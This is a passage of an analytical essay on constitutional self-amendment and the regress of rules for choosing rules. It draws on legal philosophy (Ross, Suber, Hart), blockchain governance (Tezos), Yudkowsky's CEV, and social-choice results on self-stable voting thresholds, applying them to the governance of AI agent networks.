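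Changing the links can have a similar effect. If B and C stop listening to A after the first round, they stay at 35%, and A gradually moves to 35% too. If they stop after the second round, the group settles on 45.5%.

*From classical to modern opinion dynamics* (2019) describes the DeGroot–Friedkin model, in which the weights change from one topic to the next. An agent's confidence depends on its past success, because the weight it gives itself is set to the influence it had on the previous topic. Suppose A always divides its remaining weight equally between B and C, and they give all of their remaining weight to A. A's share of the influence then rises from 5/7 to 6/8, 7/9, 8/10 and so on towards 1, which makes A close to a dictator.

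### Leaders among identical agents

Something similar may happen among real AI agents. Olivier Auber's *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) describes sessions where agents running on the same language model drew on a shared canvas. Each agent controlled a 20-by-20-pixel grid and could see the whole picture. Nobody told the agents what to draw, though their instructions changed over four phases.

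| Phase | What agents did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed the canvas and drew without further limits | Elaborate separate drawings, with no common form |
| 2 | Described the canvas within a word limit, or copied a neighbour if they couldn't | Simpler shared forms, and more copying of some agents than others |
| 3 | Tried to make the canvas hard to produce but easy to describe, with scores from an observing agent | Joint pictures, including a cat drinking milk |
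| 4 | Also tried to predict the canvas, and saw a ranking of the best predictors | Leaders and followers, who changed places when a new pattern spread |

In the fourth phase, agents found it easier to predict the canvas by copying good predictors. This made the good predictors' drawings more common and so easier to predict, which kept those agents ahead. Auber calls this a functional hierarchy of value, in which an agent that others follow is worth more, and attributes it to the network because all the agents started out the same. He concludes that aligning each agent separately is not enough to determine what they will do together.

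The conclusion is plausible, but these sessions are weak evidence for it. They had between 9 and 25 agents and lasted about an hour. In the fourth phase, agents saw a ranking and could preferentially follow the best predictors, so it is not surprising that leaders appeared. Auber answers that unequal copying had already begun in the second phase, before there was any ranking. That is a fair point, but agents in that phase were also told to copy when the canvas was too complex, and he did not control for their positions on the canvas or in the sequence of prompts. "Value" here means only standing in the network, so the study is about influence and does not show that moral values emerge from interaction.

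Other work suggests that the wider point holds beyond one drawing game. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) identifies the structure of interactions as a key factor in collective behaviour, and cites simulations in which groups developed biases that their members individually lacked. The agents' own values still matter, and *Human Values Matter* (2026) studies how the mix of values in a community influences its development. In DeGroot's model, too, the result depends on both the starting views and the links.

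### Weights that nobody chose

A's share of 5/7 results from the averaging rule and the weights that the agents give one another. If nobody decided on that share, it is not a specification in the strict sense. The weak relocation claim requires only the rule and the weights. The agents need both to get from round 0 to round 1, and the two together form the group's aggregation rule, a weighted average, even if nobody writes it down.

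The complaint that designers impose their ethics on everyone else also depends on who set the weights. If a designer set them all, the designer could have calculated A's 5/7 share of the influence with a few lines of algebra, and ignorance would be a poor excuse. If the agents chose whom to trust, the designer fixed only the averaging procedure, and it would be misleading to say that the designer gave A most of the influence. In that case, the reply from interaction partly succeeds.

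That success disadvantages B and C, who can't ask anyone to justify A's share and have no clause to amend.

An operator can also deliberately arrange a weight that looks like a by-product of the network. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) treats who observes whom as a way to govern a group, even when the agents' incentives and interactions are fixed. An operator could favour A by choosing who observes whom, without changing any agent or writing down a voting weight.

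### Leaving and starting a rival

People who dislike the result might leave. If the fund can be divided, B and C could start their own network and spend nothing on the environment, while A spends 70% of its part. The threat of leaving could also change the rule. Suppose belonging to the common network is worth as much to B and C as 30 percentage points of the fund. They would then accept spending up to 30% on the environment, but not 50%. Keeping them would require A's share of influence to fall from 5/7 to 3/7, which A could achieve by lowering its weight on itself from 0.8 to 1/3.

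Being able to leave a network therefore reduces dependence on one aggregation rule without requiring agreement on a better one. Auber's first test of a legitimate network is whether people can freely enter and leave it, and his second is whether its designers and managers are subject to the same conditions as everyone else. He thinks his experiment passes both. It may pass them within the canvas, but the experimenter wrote the word limit and the ranking, and the agents could not change either.

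A right to leave requires common rules. If A keeps the whole fund, B and C can leave but have nothing to start with, so some rule must settle what leavers take with them. Tang wants the law to require platforms to let users move their data and stay in contact with people on other platforms, since few will leave if they lose everyone they know. A legislature or regulator would have to set these rules and enforce them against the networks that profit most from keeping people in.

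Leaving a network also doesn't free people from its effects. Being outside the Swedish electorate didn't protect the Danes near Barsebäck from the nuclear plant there. Young children, animals and future people can't leave, so someone else would have to decide for them. The threat of leaving works only if the network needs its members. If Plex is right that the most competitive systems will be those that spend least on people, such a system might be better off without B and C.

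## Rules for changing the rules

People who can't leave a network can still try to change its rules. In Freedman's design only the operators could change them, but a more ambitious design might let members revise the whole constitutional layer, including the amendment rule, through the layer's own procedure. No starting rule would then have to be permanent. In 1969 the Danish jurist and logician Alf Ross argued that a legal system cannot use its amendment rule to change that same rule without contradicting itself.

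### Ross's puzzle

Suppose that under a club's amendment rule, G_1, an amendment is valid if and only if at least two thirds of the members vote for it. Seventy per cent of them vote to replace G_1 with G_2, which requires only a simple majority. Ross treats a change in the law as a deduction. The philosopher Peter Suber, in *Self-Application*, sets the deduction out in roughly these steps:

1. An amendment is valid if and only if two thirds of the members vote for it (G_1).
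2. Two thirds of the members have voted for G_2.
3. Therefore G_2 is valid.

If G_2 is valid, a later amendment with 55% support will pass, but under G_1 it would fail. The conclusion therefore contradicts the first premise, which cannot happen in a valid deduction from consistent premises. Ross inferred that an amendment rule cannot authorise its own replacement. If it is also the highest rule in the system, nothing else can authorise a replacement either, so it can never lawfully change.

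Ross answers the objection that G_1 and G_2 are never in force together by arguing that G_2 gets its authority from G_1. If G_1 lapses when G_2 takes effect, the deduction loses a premise just as it reaches its conclusion. Suber agrees that timing doesn't save the deduction.

A computer program, though, can avoid the contradiction by applying the old and new rules at different times. An instruction to replace x with x + 1 can turn 3 into 4 without implying that 3 equals 4. A program can likewise use G_1 to check the vote, store G_2 in its place and apply G_2 from the next round. Ross's puzzle therefore doesn't prevent anyone from building a system that changes its own amendment rule, but being able to build one doesn't explain why anybody should treat the new rule as legitimate.

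A system with two amendment procedures could avoid the puzzle. If a members' vote can change the rules for a council, and the council can change the rules for the members' vote, neither procedure has to apply to itself. Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, calls this the see-saw method. He adds that such a system may be unable to reach every arrangement its members want.

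### What stands behind the last rule

Ross's own solution was an unwritten rule above the constitution that authorises changes to the amendment clause. If G_t is the amendment rule in force in round t, one way to write this higher rule is

θ_(t+1) = G_t(θ_t, v_t), for every t

This line stays fixed even when G_t changes from round to round. On Ross's view, then, there is a permanent last rule, which goes beyond the weak relocation claim that something must come first. But the permanent rule has hardly any content. G_t could require unanimity, a simple majority or one person's consent, so the rule gives little support to the strong claim.

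Suber calls Ross's unwritten higher rule a fiction. He found that 47 of the 50 American states had used their constitutional amendment clauses to change those same clauses, and that no court had struck down any of these changes. He accepts that self-amendment may be contradictory, but he thinks law can tolerate the contradiction because law is whatever people and officials accept as law. The court record supports this only moderately, since nobody had raised the logical objection in court. His better argument is that if every valid rule needed an earlier and higher rule to authorise it, no legal system could have started. Ross's rule doesn't solve that problem, because it would need an authority too.

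Suber builds on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In Hart's theory, the ultimate rule of a legal system is the test officials use to recognise what counts as law. It exists because they accept and use it, and no further rule authorises it. Suber goes further than many readers of Hart by holding that acceptance can also make or unmake particular rules directly. A rule declared unchangeable therefore lasts only as long as people accept it.

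On Hart's view, a last rule can exist without anybody having specified it in advance, because a practice can develop gradually. The relocation objection treats having a last rule and having specified it in advance as the same thing. On Suber's view, no rule is guaranteed to stay last. An AI network still needs somebody to install its first rules, so neither view removes the need for θ_0. But both allow θ_0 to gain its legitimacy later, from people who learn how the rules work and continue to accept them.

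Hart also distinguished two kinds of unlimited lawmaking power. A continuing power can change anything except its own future extent, while a self-embracing power can also give itself up. The distinction matters in Britain, where lawyers have disagreed about whether the House of Lords could lawfully vote to abolish itself. In an AI network, it determines whether a majority may vote to hand all later decisions to one company. A rule forbidding this would be a permanent specification, but without such a rule a single vote could end all later voting. Suber doubts that a legal system can make either choice irrevocable, because later generations can refuse to recognise it.

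### Making a protected rule changeable

Suber created a game, Nomic, to explore self-amendment. Players take turns proposing rule changes, and everyone votes on them. At the start, rules 101 to 116 are "immutable" and rules 201 to 213 are "mutable". The labels are slightly misleading, because players can change an immutable rule if they first make it mutable, a step Suber calls transmutation.

FOLDOC, an online dictionary of computing, reproduces rule 103, which defines the permitted kinds of rule change. Players may enact, repeal or amend mutable rules, and they may transmute a rule from one type to the other. Rule 103 is itself immutable, but players can get rid of the protection it provides in two votes:

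| Stage | Rule 103 | What players can do to an immutable rule |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Immutable | Transmute it |
| After a vote to transmute rule 103 | Mutable, with the same wording | Transmute it |
| After a vote to amend rule 103 | Mutable, with new wording | Amend or repeal it directly |

Both votes rely on rule 103. Afterwards, every other protected rule is also easier to change, including rule 101, which requires players to obey the rules. The order of the votes can therefore matter a great deal, because players who would never agree to weaken rule 101 might agree to simplify rule 103 without noticing that this removes a safeguard from rule 101.

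A German philosopher wrote to Suber that rule 101 should lie outside the game, where players could not amend it. Suber replies in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* that he included it precisely so that they could, and that if they do, they deserve what they get. The two levels of rules are meant only to stop the foundations from changing radically in a few moves. This is reasonable for a game, where a bad amendment does little harm, but less reassuring for a system that affects people who had no vote.

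Even a game with no permanent rules depends on something outside its rules. The players have to agree that a vote took place and that a new sentence is now a rule. If they stop agreeing, no rule can settle the dispute, because they would also have to agree on what that rule means. Hart's theory describes legal systems in much the same way.

### Article Five and amendments that courts reject

The United States Constitution is harder to amend. Under Article Five, two thirds of each house of Congress can propose an amendment, or two thirds of the state legislatures can require Congress to call a convention to propose one. Three quarters of the states, currently 38 of 50, must then ratify it through their legislatures or special conventions, whichever Congress chooses. Any 13 states can therefore block an amendment.

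Article Five entrenched three other parts of the Constitution. Until 1808, no amendment could affect a clause protecting the import of slaves or one restricting direct taxes. The third protection has no end date. No state can lose its equal representation in the Senate without its consent, even if the other 49 states want the change.

The states may be able to get round this by first ratifying an amendment that deletes the protection, and then ratifying another that gives larger states more senators. *A Fossilised Constitution?* (2004) examines this kind of "double amendment" as a way to overcome clauses that forbid change. The method resembles transmutation in Nomic. Some constitutional clauses also forbid their own amendment, to prevent double amendment. Suber gives the example "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended" in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of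 the Amendment Clause Itself*. Article Five has no such wording for its Senate clause, and scholars disagree about whether the two-step method would be lawful. Nobody has tested it, and the states have never formally amended Article Five.

Courts in some countries reject amendments that followed the written procedure correctly, so that procedure may not be the whole amendment rule. In 1951, the Indian Supreme Court held that the power to amend the constitution was unlimited. In the following decades it reversed this and held that an amendment must not violate the constitution's "basic structure". The judges thus changed what counted as a valid amendment without using the amendment procedure. In January 2024, Israel's Supreme Court ruled by 12 to 3 that it could reject amendments to the Basic Laws in extreme circumstances, and by 8 to 7 it struck one down. No American court has held an amendment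 unconstitutional.

Supporters of this doctrine argue that some changes are too fundamental to count as amendments. Thomas Cooley, a nineteenth-century American judge, thought turning a democratic republic into a monarchy would be a revolution and would need a new constitution. Critics such as the law professor Mike Rappaport object that the doctrine would let a few unelected judges overrule a huge majority of the people.

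The founders may also have been less representative than the people who now want to amend their work. The Australian legal scholar Adrienne Stone points out that women and Aboriginal people were excluded from writing Australia's constitution in the 1890s but can take part in amending it. The same could happen with an AI network whose first members were a few thousand volunteers from rich countries. If judges or developers later blocked amendments to preserve the network's original character, they would be protecting that small group's choices from a much broader group.

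### A blockchain that changed its own voting procedure

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep by following the same software rules, called a protocol. On many blockchains, changing the protocol can split the network if some operators refuse to install the new version. Tezos has a built-in procedure for proposing, choosing, testing and activating changes. Participants called delegates vote, and their voting power depends on how many tokens back them. Tezos' *Governance and self-amendment* explains that the protocol schedules and runs the stages automatically.

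According to Nomadic Labs' *amendment process*, when Tezos launched, a proposal needed a quorum of 80% of voting power, and 80% of the votes for or against it had to be in favour. If everyone who took part voted for or against, it therefore needed the support of at least 64% of all voting power. But slightly more than 20% could block it by not taking part. Tezos's creator, Arthur Breitman, told CoinDesk in *In First, Tezos Blockchain Activates Upgrade By Token Holder Voting* that turnout passed 80% twice in the first upgrade adopted this way. One of the network's operators told CoinDesk that she had worried about voter apathy and fatigue.

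The next upgrade, Babylon, changed the quorum. The Block's *Babylon upgrade activates on Tezos* (2019) reports that it altered the governance mechanism. The new calculation uses a moving average of turnout that gives more weight to recent votes. For example, if the new average were 80% of the old one plus 20% of the latest turnout, a vote in which half the voting power took part would lower an average of 80% to 74%. A run of low turnouts would lower it further, so a quorum based on it could adapt to a less active electorate. The delegates approved this change under the old quorum rule.

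Another upgrade, Edo, changed the procedure more visibly. Tezos' *History of amendments* records that Edo, which took effect in February 2021, shortened each voting period to five cycles (a cycle is a fixed number of blocks) and added a fifth period, called Adoption, to the four-period process through which Edo itself had passed.

According to Tezos' *The Amendment (and Voting) Process*, the last block before activation belongs to the old protocol and the next block to the new one. Because the amendment procedure is part of the protocol, later proposals follow the new version, which may have different periods, a different quorum or a different way of selecting proposals. Tezos thus implements θ_(t+1) = G_t(θ_t, v_t) in working software, without any of the trouble that Ross found in the legal case.

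Tezos is good evidence that a system can revise its amendment rule through that same rule. It is weaker evidence that participants would revise the rule in ways that cost them power. Babylon and Edo changed the timing and the turnout requirement but left token holders in control. Taking votes away from the largest holders would be much harder, since they have the most votes with which to stop it. (There are formal results on when a rule survives a vote on replacing it.)

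### A starting process meant to replace itself

An AI system could also begin with a process whose first task is to find a better one. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, calls this an "initial dynamic". It would extrapolate humanity's wishes, then determine what code people with the extrapolated wishes would want to run. The result might be an improved version of the same process, a legislature, a constitution or no AI at all.

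| Part | What Yudkowsky fixes at the start | What he leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | All humans alive at the time | Whether to include others, such as chimpanzees |
| Measurement | Extrapolation from models of people's minds | A better definition of what people want |
| Aggregation | One collective answer, based on wishes that many people strongly share | Whether individuals should later decide for themselves |
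| Rights | None | A bill of rights, perhaps a permanent one |
| Amendment | The ability to replace the whole process | What replaces it |

Yudkowsky gives several reasons for fixing so little. Programmers can be wrong about morality, and even the wisest people alive may look barbaric to their descendants. Programmers also have no right to a bigger say than anyone else. If they wrote their own principles into the design, other groups would have a reason to fight them for control of the project. He tests his design by asking what advice he would give to terrorists who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would not want them to write their own morality into it, so he tries not to write in his.

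He accepts the weak relocation claim. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", he writes, and the process needs a precise first definition of what people want before it can look for a better one. He also expects that different starting definitions could lead to different final ones. He wants to avoid early choices that nobody can undo, so he rejects a system that gives each person their own wish from the start. A collective process could later decide to let individuals go their own way, but separate individuals would have no way to change the rules on how they affect one another.

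He revised his aggregation rule while writing the paper because of the same concern. He had first proposed that blocking an action should take less agreement than carrying one out. He then realised that a rule requiring compromise is very hard to remove, because removing it also requires compromise. For example, if changing the rules takes 90% agreement, any group larger than 10% can keep that requirement in place. He decided that a sufficiently strong majority should be able to rewrite the process completely.

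That flexibility carries a serious risk. Yudkowsky calls it "a real possibility" that 80% of humanity would vote to exclude the other 20%. He still refuses to start with a list of rights, because he thinks he would get at least three of ten wrong. His main safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it. This relies heavily on one person's judgement, and he admits that people today would find something horrifying in even a good future, much as people in 1800 would have been horrified by the year 2000.

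Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, answers the objection that whoever picks the method for combining people's wishes really decides the outcome. It replies that some methods still impose less on other people than the alternatives do. This is a good answer to the strong claim, which would treat a programmer who consults everyone the same as one who consults nobody. But it does not make the first method safe. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts Cederborg's objection to bargaining with a random vote as the fallback. He adds that if hell were 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the 1% of people who most wanted to create a hell for everyone else could take control of the whole future.

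Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that programmers need not get the process exactly right the first time. The 2023 note suggests this is true of only some mistakes. An initial dynamic can correct a poor definition of wisdom if it can still recognise better ones, but it may never correct a bargaining rule that has already given control to people who benefit from keeping it. Arbital advises against using the proposal for a first advanced AI and suggests giving that AI a more limited task instead.

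### Who can change the program

Suber's reply to Ross depends on people's ability to stop accepting a rule. Judges and officials can ignore a supposedly permanent clause, and once enough of them do, the clause is no longer law in practice. Software applies a rule whether or not people accept it. If every member of a network rejected its two-thirds rule, the program would still block a proposal with 60% support.

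Somebody with access to the machines could change that rule in an afternoon, with or without a vote. Where an operator has such access, a more accurate description of how the constitutional layer changes is

θ_(t+1) = o_t if the operator intervenes in round t

θ_(t+1) = G_t(θ_t, v_t) otherwise

Here o_t is the set of rules the operator installs. However carefully the members wrote G_t, it applies only when the operator does not intervene. Control of the machines is therefore an unwritten amendment rule that outranks the written one. A network that publishes its voting rules but not who can change its code has left out its most powerful amendment procedure.

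Acceptance still matters, but it matters most among the people who control the machines and those who can compel them. Engineers might refuse to make an unauthorised change, and a court might order a company to reverse one. Members with no access to the machines and no court willing to act for them can object without changing anything.

Dividing control reduces this risk. If a Tezos operator privately altered the protocol on one computer, that computer would no longer agree with the others, so an unauthorised change would need the cooperation of many operators. An AI network could similarly require three of five independent institutions to approve any change to its code. This would be safer than trusting one company, but the three-of-five requirement would then be the highest amendment rule, and the designers would have to choose the five institutions.

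Yudkowsky would forbid programmers to steer a running process but allow them to switch it off. Even an off switch gives them some control, because they could reject results until they got one they liked, so he suggests allowing about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. He also expects that programmers must eventually set the AI "irrevocably in motion" and give up any special role. Operators could then no longer override the members, but they also could not repair a fault that the system's own amendment rule failed to correct.

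## Whether choosing a rule for choosing rules ever ends

If a network picks its voting rule by a vote, it needs a rule for that vote, and it can't choose the second rule by a vote without a third. Write a for the network's behaviour, v for its members' inputs, r_1 for the rule that turns v into a, r_2 for the rule that picks r_1, and so on. Then

a = r_1(v), r_1 = r_2(v), r_2 = r_3(v), …

In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) credit the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock with raising this problem in 1962, but criticize them for avoiding it by concentrating on unanimous consent. Stopping at unanimity is attractive because nobody has to live under a rule they rejected. But it lets any one person block every rule, and somebody must still decide who has to consent. Hart argued that the chain ends in a practice people accept. Economists have asked whether it can also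 end through voting, either because a rule would survive a vote on replacing it or because rules further up the chain all lead to the same result.

### Thresholds that survive a vote on themselves

Barbera and Jackson study a group of n members who vote on one proposed change at a time. Their rules are thresholds. Under threshold s, a change passes if at least s members vote for it, and otherwise the status quo stays. U_i(s) measures how much member i likes threshold s. A threshold s is self-stable if, for every other threshold s′,

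the number of members with U_i(s′) > U_i(s) is less than s

In other words, no alternative has enough supporters to replace the current threshold under that threshold.

Suppose a committee of five can set its threshold at 3, 4 or 5 votes. Each member has a favourite threshold and prefers thresholds closer to it.

| Current threshold | Three favour 5, two favour 3 | Three favour 3, two favour 5 |
|---|---|---|
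| 3 | Voted out, because three members want a higher one and need only three votes | Survives, because only two want a higher one |
| 4 | Survives, because three want 5 but need four votes | Survives, because three want 3 but need four votes |
| 5 | Survives, because only two want a lower one | Survives, because three want a lower one but need five votes |

In the second committee, a majority prefers 3 to both of the other thresholds but can't remove either of them, so the committee keeps whichever threshold it starts with. Self-stability ends the regress here, since the members can vote on their rule as often as they like without changing it. But the result still depends on the starting threshold, so a founder who prefers 5 can secure it by setting it at the start.

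*Emergence World* (2026) describes a platform for observing AI agents over long periods. The agents start with a constitution that they can amend if at least 70% of all agents vote in favour. That threshold is part of the constitution, so changing it also requires a 70% vote. The threshold is self-stable if no alternative would get enough votes to replace it. This depends on the agents' preferences over thresholds, which the designers may not know when they write the constitution.

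### What members expect to vote for

The committee example takes the members' favourites as given. Barbera and Jackson derive them from how people expect to vote. Member i will support a future change with probability p_i, independently of the others, and gets utility 1 if the group's decision matches her vote and 0 otherwise. She has to judge thresholds before she knows the proposal. Once everyone knows which side they are on, a vote on the threshold is pointless, because supporters of the change either have enough votes to pass it already or too few to lower the threshold.

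A member's favourite threshold is the smallest number k such that, if exactly k members supported a change, she would probably be one of them.

Suppose a group has six reformers, who each support a change with probability 0.99, and four conservatives, who each support it with probability 0.01. If exactly three members support a change, they are almost certainly all reformers, so each reformer has slightly less than a one-half chance of being among them. If exactly four support it, the chance is nearly two thirds. The reformers therefore prefer a threshold of 4 votes to pass a change, and by the same reasoning the conservatives prefer a threshold of 8.

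If this group starts with a simple majority of six votes, the reformers can lower the threshold to four. But four votes are then enough to change it again, so the conservatives can raise it to eight. The reformers have only six votes, so they can't undo this and are worse off than when they started.

They would have done better to stop at 5, since the four conservatives could not have raised the threshold from there. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) considers such forward-looking voters, who may reject an attractive change because of what it would lead to. A rule can therefore be stable only because its members look ahead, so a designer who relies on its stability is also assuming something about how they reason.

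If everyone has the same p_i, every member prefers a simple majority, even in a group that opposes nearly all changes. With an odd number of members, it is then the only self-stable threshold. Mixed groups are less predictable, and some have no self-stable threshold at all. Barbera and Jackson give an example with five members:

| Members | Probability of supporting a change | Favourite threshold |
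|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3/8 | 3 |
| 5 | 3/16 | 4 |

If the threshold is 3, the first three members can lower it to 2. If it is 2, the other two can raise it back to 3, so the group could alternate between 2 and 3 forever. Four members would lower a threshold of 4, and everyone rejects 1 and 5.

Forbidding thresholds below a simple majority solves the problem. In this group, a threshold of 3 then survives because only one member wants it higher. Barbera and Jackson prove that under this restriction, the median of the members' favourites among the allowed thresholds is always self-stable. There is also an independent reason for the restriction, since low thresholds could let two opposing halves of a group keep reversing each other's decisions. But the members did not vote for the restriction that ends the cycle, so a critic can fairly say that whoever drew up the list of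 permitted thresholds made part of the decision.

### A separate threshold for amendments

Many organisations use one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing their rules. Barbera and Jackson write such a constitution as (s, S), where s is the number of votes needed for an ordinary decision and S is the number needed to replace s. The constitution is self-stable if no alternative to s has the support of S or more members.

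At least one such constitution now exists for every group. If ordinary decisions need a simple majority and changing that threshold needs unanimity, the constitution is self-stable whatever the members' probabilities. At least one member always wants the ordinary threshold to be no higher than a simple majority, and at least one wants it to be no lower, so neither raising nor lowering it can get everybody's vote. The members' median favourite is also self-stable as the ordinary threshold when changing it needs a simple majority or more, but a designer has to know the members' preferences to find it.

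The more familiar combination of a simple majority for ordinary decisions and two thirds for amendments can fail. Suppose a group has 11 reformers and 5 conservatives, with the same probabilities as before. A simple majority is 9, and the reformers would prefer a lower threshold. Two thirds of 16 is about 10.7, so their 11 votes are enough to lower it.

California once had a combination of voting rules that was even easier to overturn. Until 2000, school bonds needed two thirds of the vote, but voters could change that requirement through a ballot proposition that needed only a simple majority. Proposition 39 lowered the requirement to 55% and passed with 53.4% of the vote, which would not have met the new threshold.

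These results explain when s survives, but they take S as given. Barbera and Jackson acknowledge in a footnote that a group could have another rule for amending the pair (s, S), and further rules above that. Using only two thresholds assumes that S applies at every higher level. This assumption is reasonable and matches some real constitutions, but it alone stops the regress in the model.

*AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing economies of AI agents, stops the regress by having people write the final rules. Its rules come in three tiers, each governed by the one above. The agents vote on rules in the lowest tier, using Copeland's method to combine their rankings, but they cannot change the top tier, which people write. This settles what the agents may decide, though it leaves open how people should choose the top tier. If they vote on it, they also need a rule for combining their votes.

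Gafni doubts that a higher threshold protects as much as it appears to. The ordinary rule usually governs budgets, appointments and emergencies, and a majority that controls those can make the amendment rule ineffective. In an AI network, for example, a simple majority might cut off funding for the staff who carry out amendments. The written S would stay the same, but no amendment would take effect without the majority's cooperation.

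### From majority rule to one person

Barbera and Jackson's thresholds treat all members alike. Gafni also considers rules that give some members more power than others, and gets much bleaker results. In one setting, each member is equally likely to support or oppose any future proposal, and members who are indifferent between two voting rules may vote either way. The only rule that can't be replaced is then a dictatorship. (The theorem covers rules that follow a unanimous vote and never reject a proposal because more people support it.)

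A group of three is enough to show how this could happen. The table gives each member's chance of getting the result they want.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of the three can pass a change | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| A and B must both agree | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Either A or B can pass a change | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| A decides alone | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A and B are indifferent between the first two rules, so both might vote for the second, and two votes are enough to adopt it. They are also indifferent between the second and third, so they might agree to that change too. Under the third rule, A can pass anything alone, so she makes herself dictator. B could have prevented this by voting against either of the first two changes.

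If indifferent members always kept the current rule, majority rule would survive in this example. Gafni finds that convention natural in the short term, but thinks that over a long enough time indifferent members may break ties in any way. This is a concern for networks that might vote on their rules thousands of times. But A and B are indifferent only because the model considers nothing except their chances of winning. A member who valued equality, or wondered what A would do next, would not be indifferent.

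The convention of keeping the current rule doesn't guarantee equality either. Gafni also asks which rules would survive whatever expectations the members share about future votes. Among rules that give members weights and set a total to reach, the survivors are exactly those where every winning group that needs all its members to pass a change has at most two people. A network would therefore have to concentrate power among very few members for its rule to last whatever they came to expect.

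### Rules that would choose themselves

In *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, Semih Koray considers rules that choose among three or more options. He requires a good rule to pick itself when a group uses it to choose among rival rules. People rank the rules by the options they would pick, so someone who prefers option a to option b also prefers a rule that would pick a to one that would pick b. If two rules would pick the same option, a person can rank them in either order.

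The Borda count can fail this test even against a dictatorship. Koray and Slinko, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, give an example in which three people rank five options:

| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d, e |
| 2 | a, b, c, d, e |
| 3 | e, b, c, d, a |

Under Borda, b gets 9 points and a gets 8, so b wins. If person 1 were dictator, a would win. Persons 1 and 2 prefer a to b, so they prefer the dictatorship to Borda. With only two candidates, Borda is the same as majority rule, so the dictatorship wins by two votes to one.

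Koray calls a rule universally self-selective if, for every set of rankings and every finite list of rival rules, it chooses itself under at least one way of breaking ties between rules. A rule is unanimous if it picks an option everyone ranks first, and neutral if it doesn't favour an option because of its name or position. Koray proves that a unanimous and neutral rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial. For such rules, universal self-selectivity is equivalent to satisfying independence of irrelevant alternatives and never picking an option when everyone prefers another. Arrow's theorem then implies that the rule must be dictatorial.

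Koray's theorem is compatible with Barbera and Jackson's finding that many stable rules have no dictator. The theorem covers only neutral rules, and a threshold above a simple majority isn't neutral because it favours the status quo. Koray's test is also much harder to pass. A self-stable threshold only has to avoid defeat in one group, while a universally self-selective rule has to succeed in every group and against every rival, however absurd. A network could reasonably decide that its rule doesn't need to beat absurd rules.

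Koray and Slinko examine that reply by letting a constitution exclude some rival rules in advance. If it admits only efficient rules, which never pick an option when everyone prefers another one, they show that a rule which can choose itself from any part of a sufficiently varied list of these rules must be either a dictatorship or a rule that picks whichever efficient option one selected person likes least. They point out that the second kind gives nobody an unfair advantage, although it disadvantages the selected person. Excluding absurd rivals therefore makes non-dictatorial rules possible, but somebody must first specify what counts as absurd.

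It is fairly easy for a rule to choose itself in a single case. Koray and Slinko describe a group of 19 people for whom four rules each pick a different option. One of the four, plurality with runoff, holds a majority vote between the two options with the most first choices.

| People | Ranking of options | Resulting ranking of rules |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | a, c, b, d | Borda, runoff, Copeland, plurality |
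| 4 | b, a, c, d | Copeland, Borda, runoff, plurality |
| 5 | c, a, b, d | Runoff, Borda, Copeland, plurality |
| 6 | d, b, a, c | Plurality, Copeland, Borda, runoff |

The Borda rule picks option a, Copeland picks b, runoff picks c and plurality picks d. When the voters vote on the rules, they rank each rule as they ranked the option it picks, so the second vote repeats the first with different labels. Each rule therefore picks itself, and adding more levels of voting would never resolve the disagreement.

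### When another level makes no difference

Even if no rule can justify itself, the regress may stop mattering in practice. *Convergent Menus of Social Choice Rules* (2017) develops an idea from Suzuki and Horita, who ask whether all the rules on a list eventually lead to the same option as a group moves up the levels of rules for choosing rules. If they do, the group can stop there, because every rule on the list would give the same result.

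In the earlier example, 70 people rank A, B, C and 30 rank B, C, A. Suppose the possible rules are plurality, Borda and anti-plurality, which picks the option that the fewest people rank last. Plurality and Borda pick A, while anti-plurality picks B. The group now votes on the three rules. The 70 who prefer A rank anti-plurality last, and the 30 who prefer B rank it first. Suppose also that 40 of the 70 put plurality first and the other 30 put Borda first, while everyone who prefers B puts plurality second. Plurality then wins the vote on rules under all three methods, so one extra level of voting is enough to settle on A.

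With a 60–40 split, the result depends on how people rank rules that lead to the same option. Plurality still picks A, but Borda and anti-plurality both pick B. If everyone breaks the tie between those two in favor of Borda, the 60 rank the rules plurality, Borda, anti-plurality, and the 40 rank them Borda, anti-plurality, plurality. This is the original vote with new labels, so the same disagreement returns and could do so at every level. But other ways of ranking the tied rules lead all three rules to A by the third vote. Suzuki and Horita count a case as weakly convergent if at least one such sequence of rankings exists, so weak convergence means only that the regress can end.

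Under that definition, they found that choosing a rule for choosing rules can almost always end. For a large group choosing among three options with these three rules, weak convergence is possible in 98.2% of cases if each person's ranking is random. In the other cases, the three rules pick three different options and each chooses itself, as in the example with 19 people. Real preferences aren't random, so the percentage is not a forecast for any actual network.

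*Convergent Menus* removes the remaining failures by changing the list of voting rules. In large groups with three options, the regress always converges when the list is Borda, instant runoff and Black's rule (which picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses Borda), except in ties whose probability approaches zero. The paper also examines the 1860 American presidential election, using political scientist William Riker's reconstruction of voters' rankings. With plurality, Borda and anti-plurality on the list, the regress can converge only on Stephen Douglas, although Abraham Lincoln won the election.

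The most important assumption for the relocation objection is that the group uses the same fixed list of rules at every level. Somebody has to supply that list, and if its rules all favour the same kind of option, their agreement is less impressive. The model also assumes that people care about rules only for their results, so it leaves out the preferences of someone who objects to a dictatorship even when it would give them what they want.

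### The same regress in one person's reasoning

A similar problem arises without voting when a person is unsure which moral theory is true. She needs a method for acting under that uncertainty, but she may also be unsure which method is right, and then unsure how to choose between methods.

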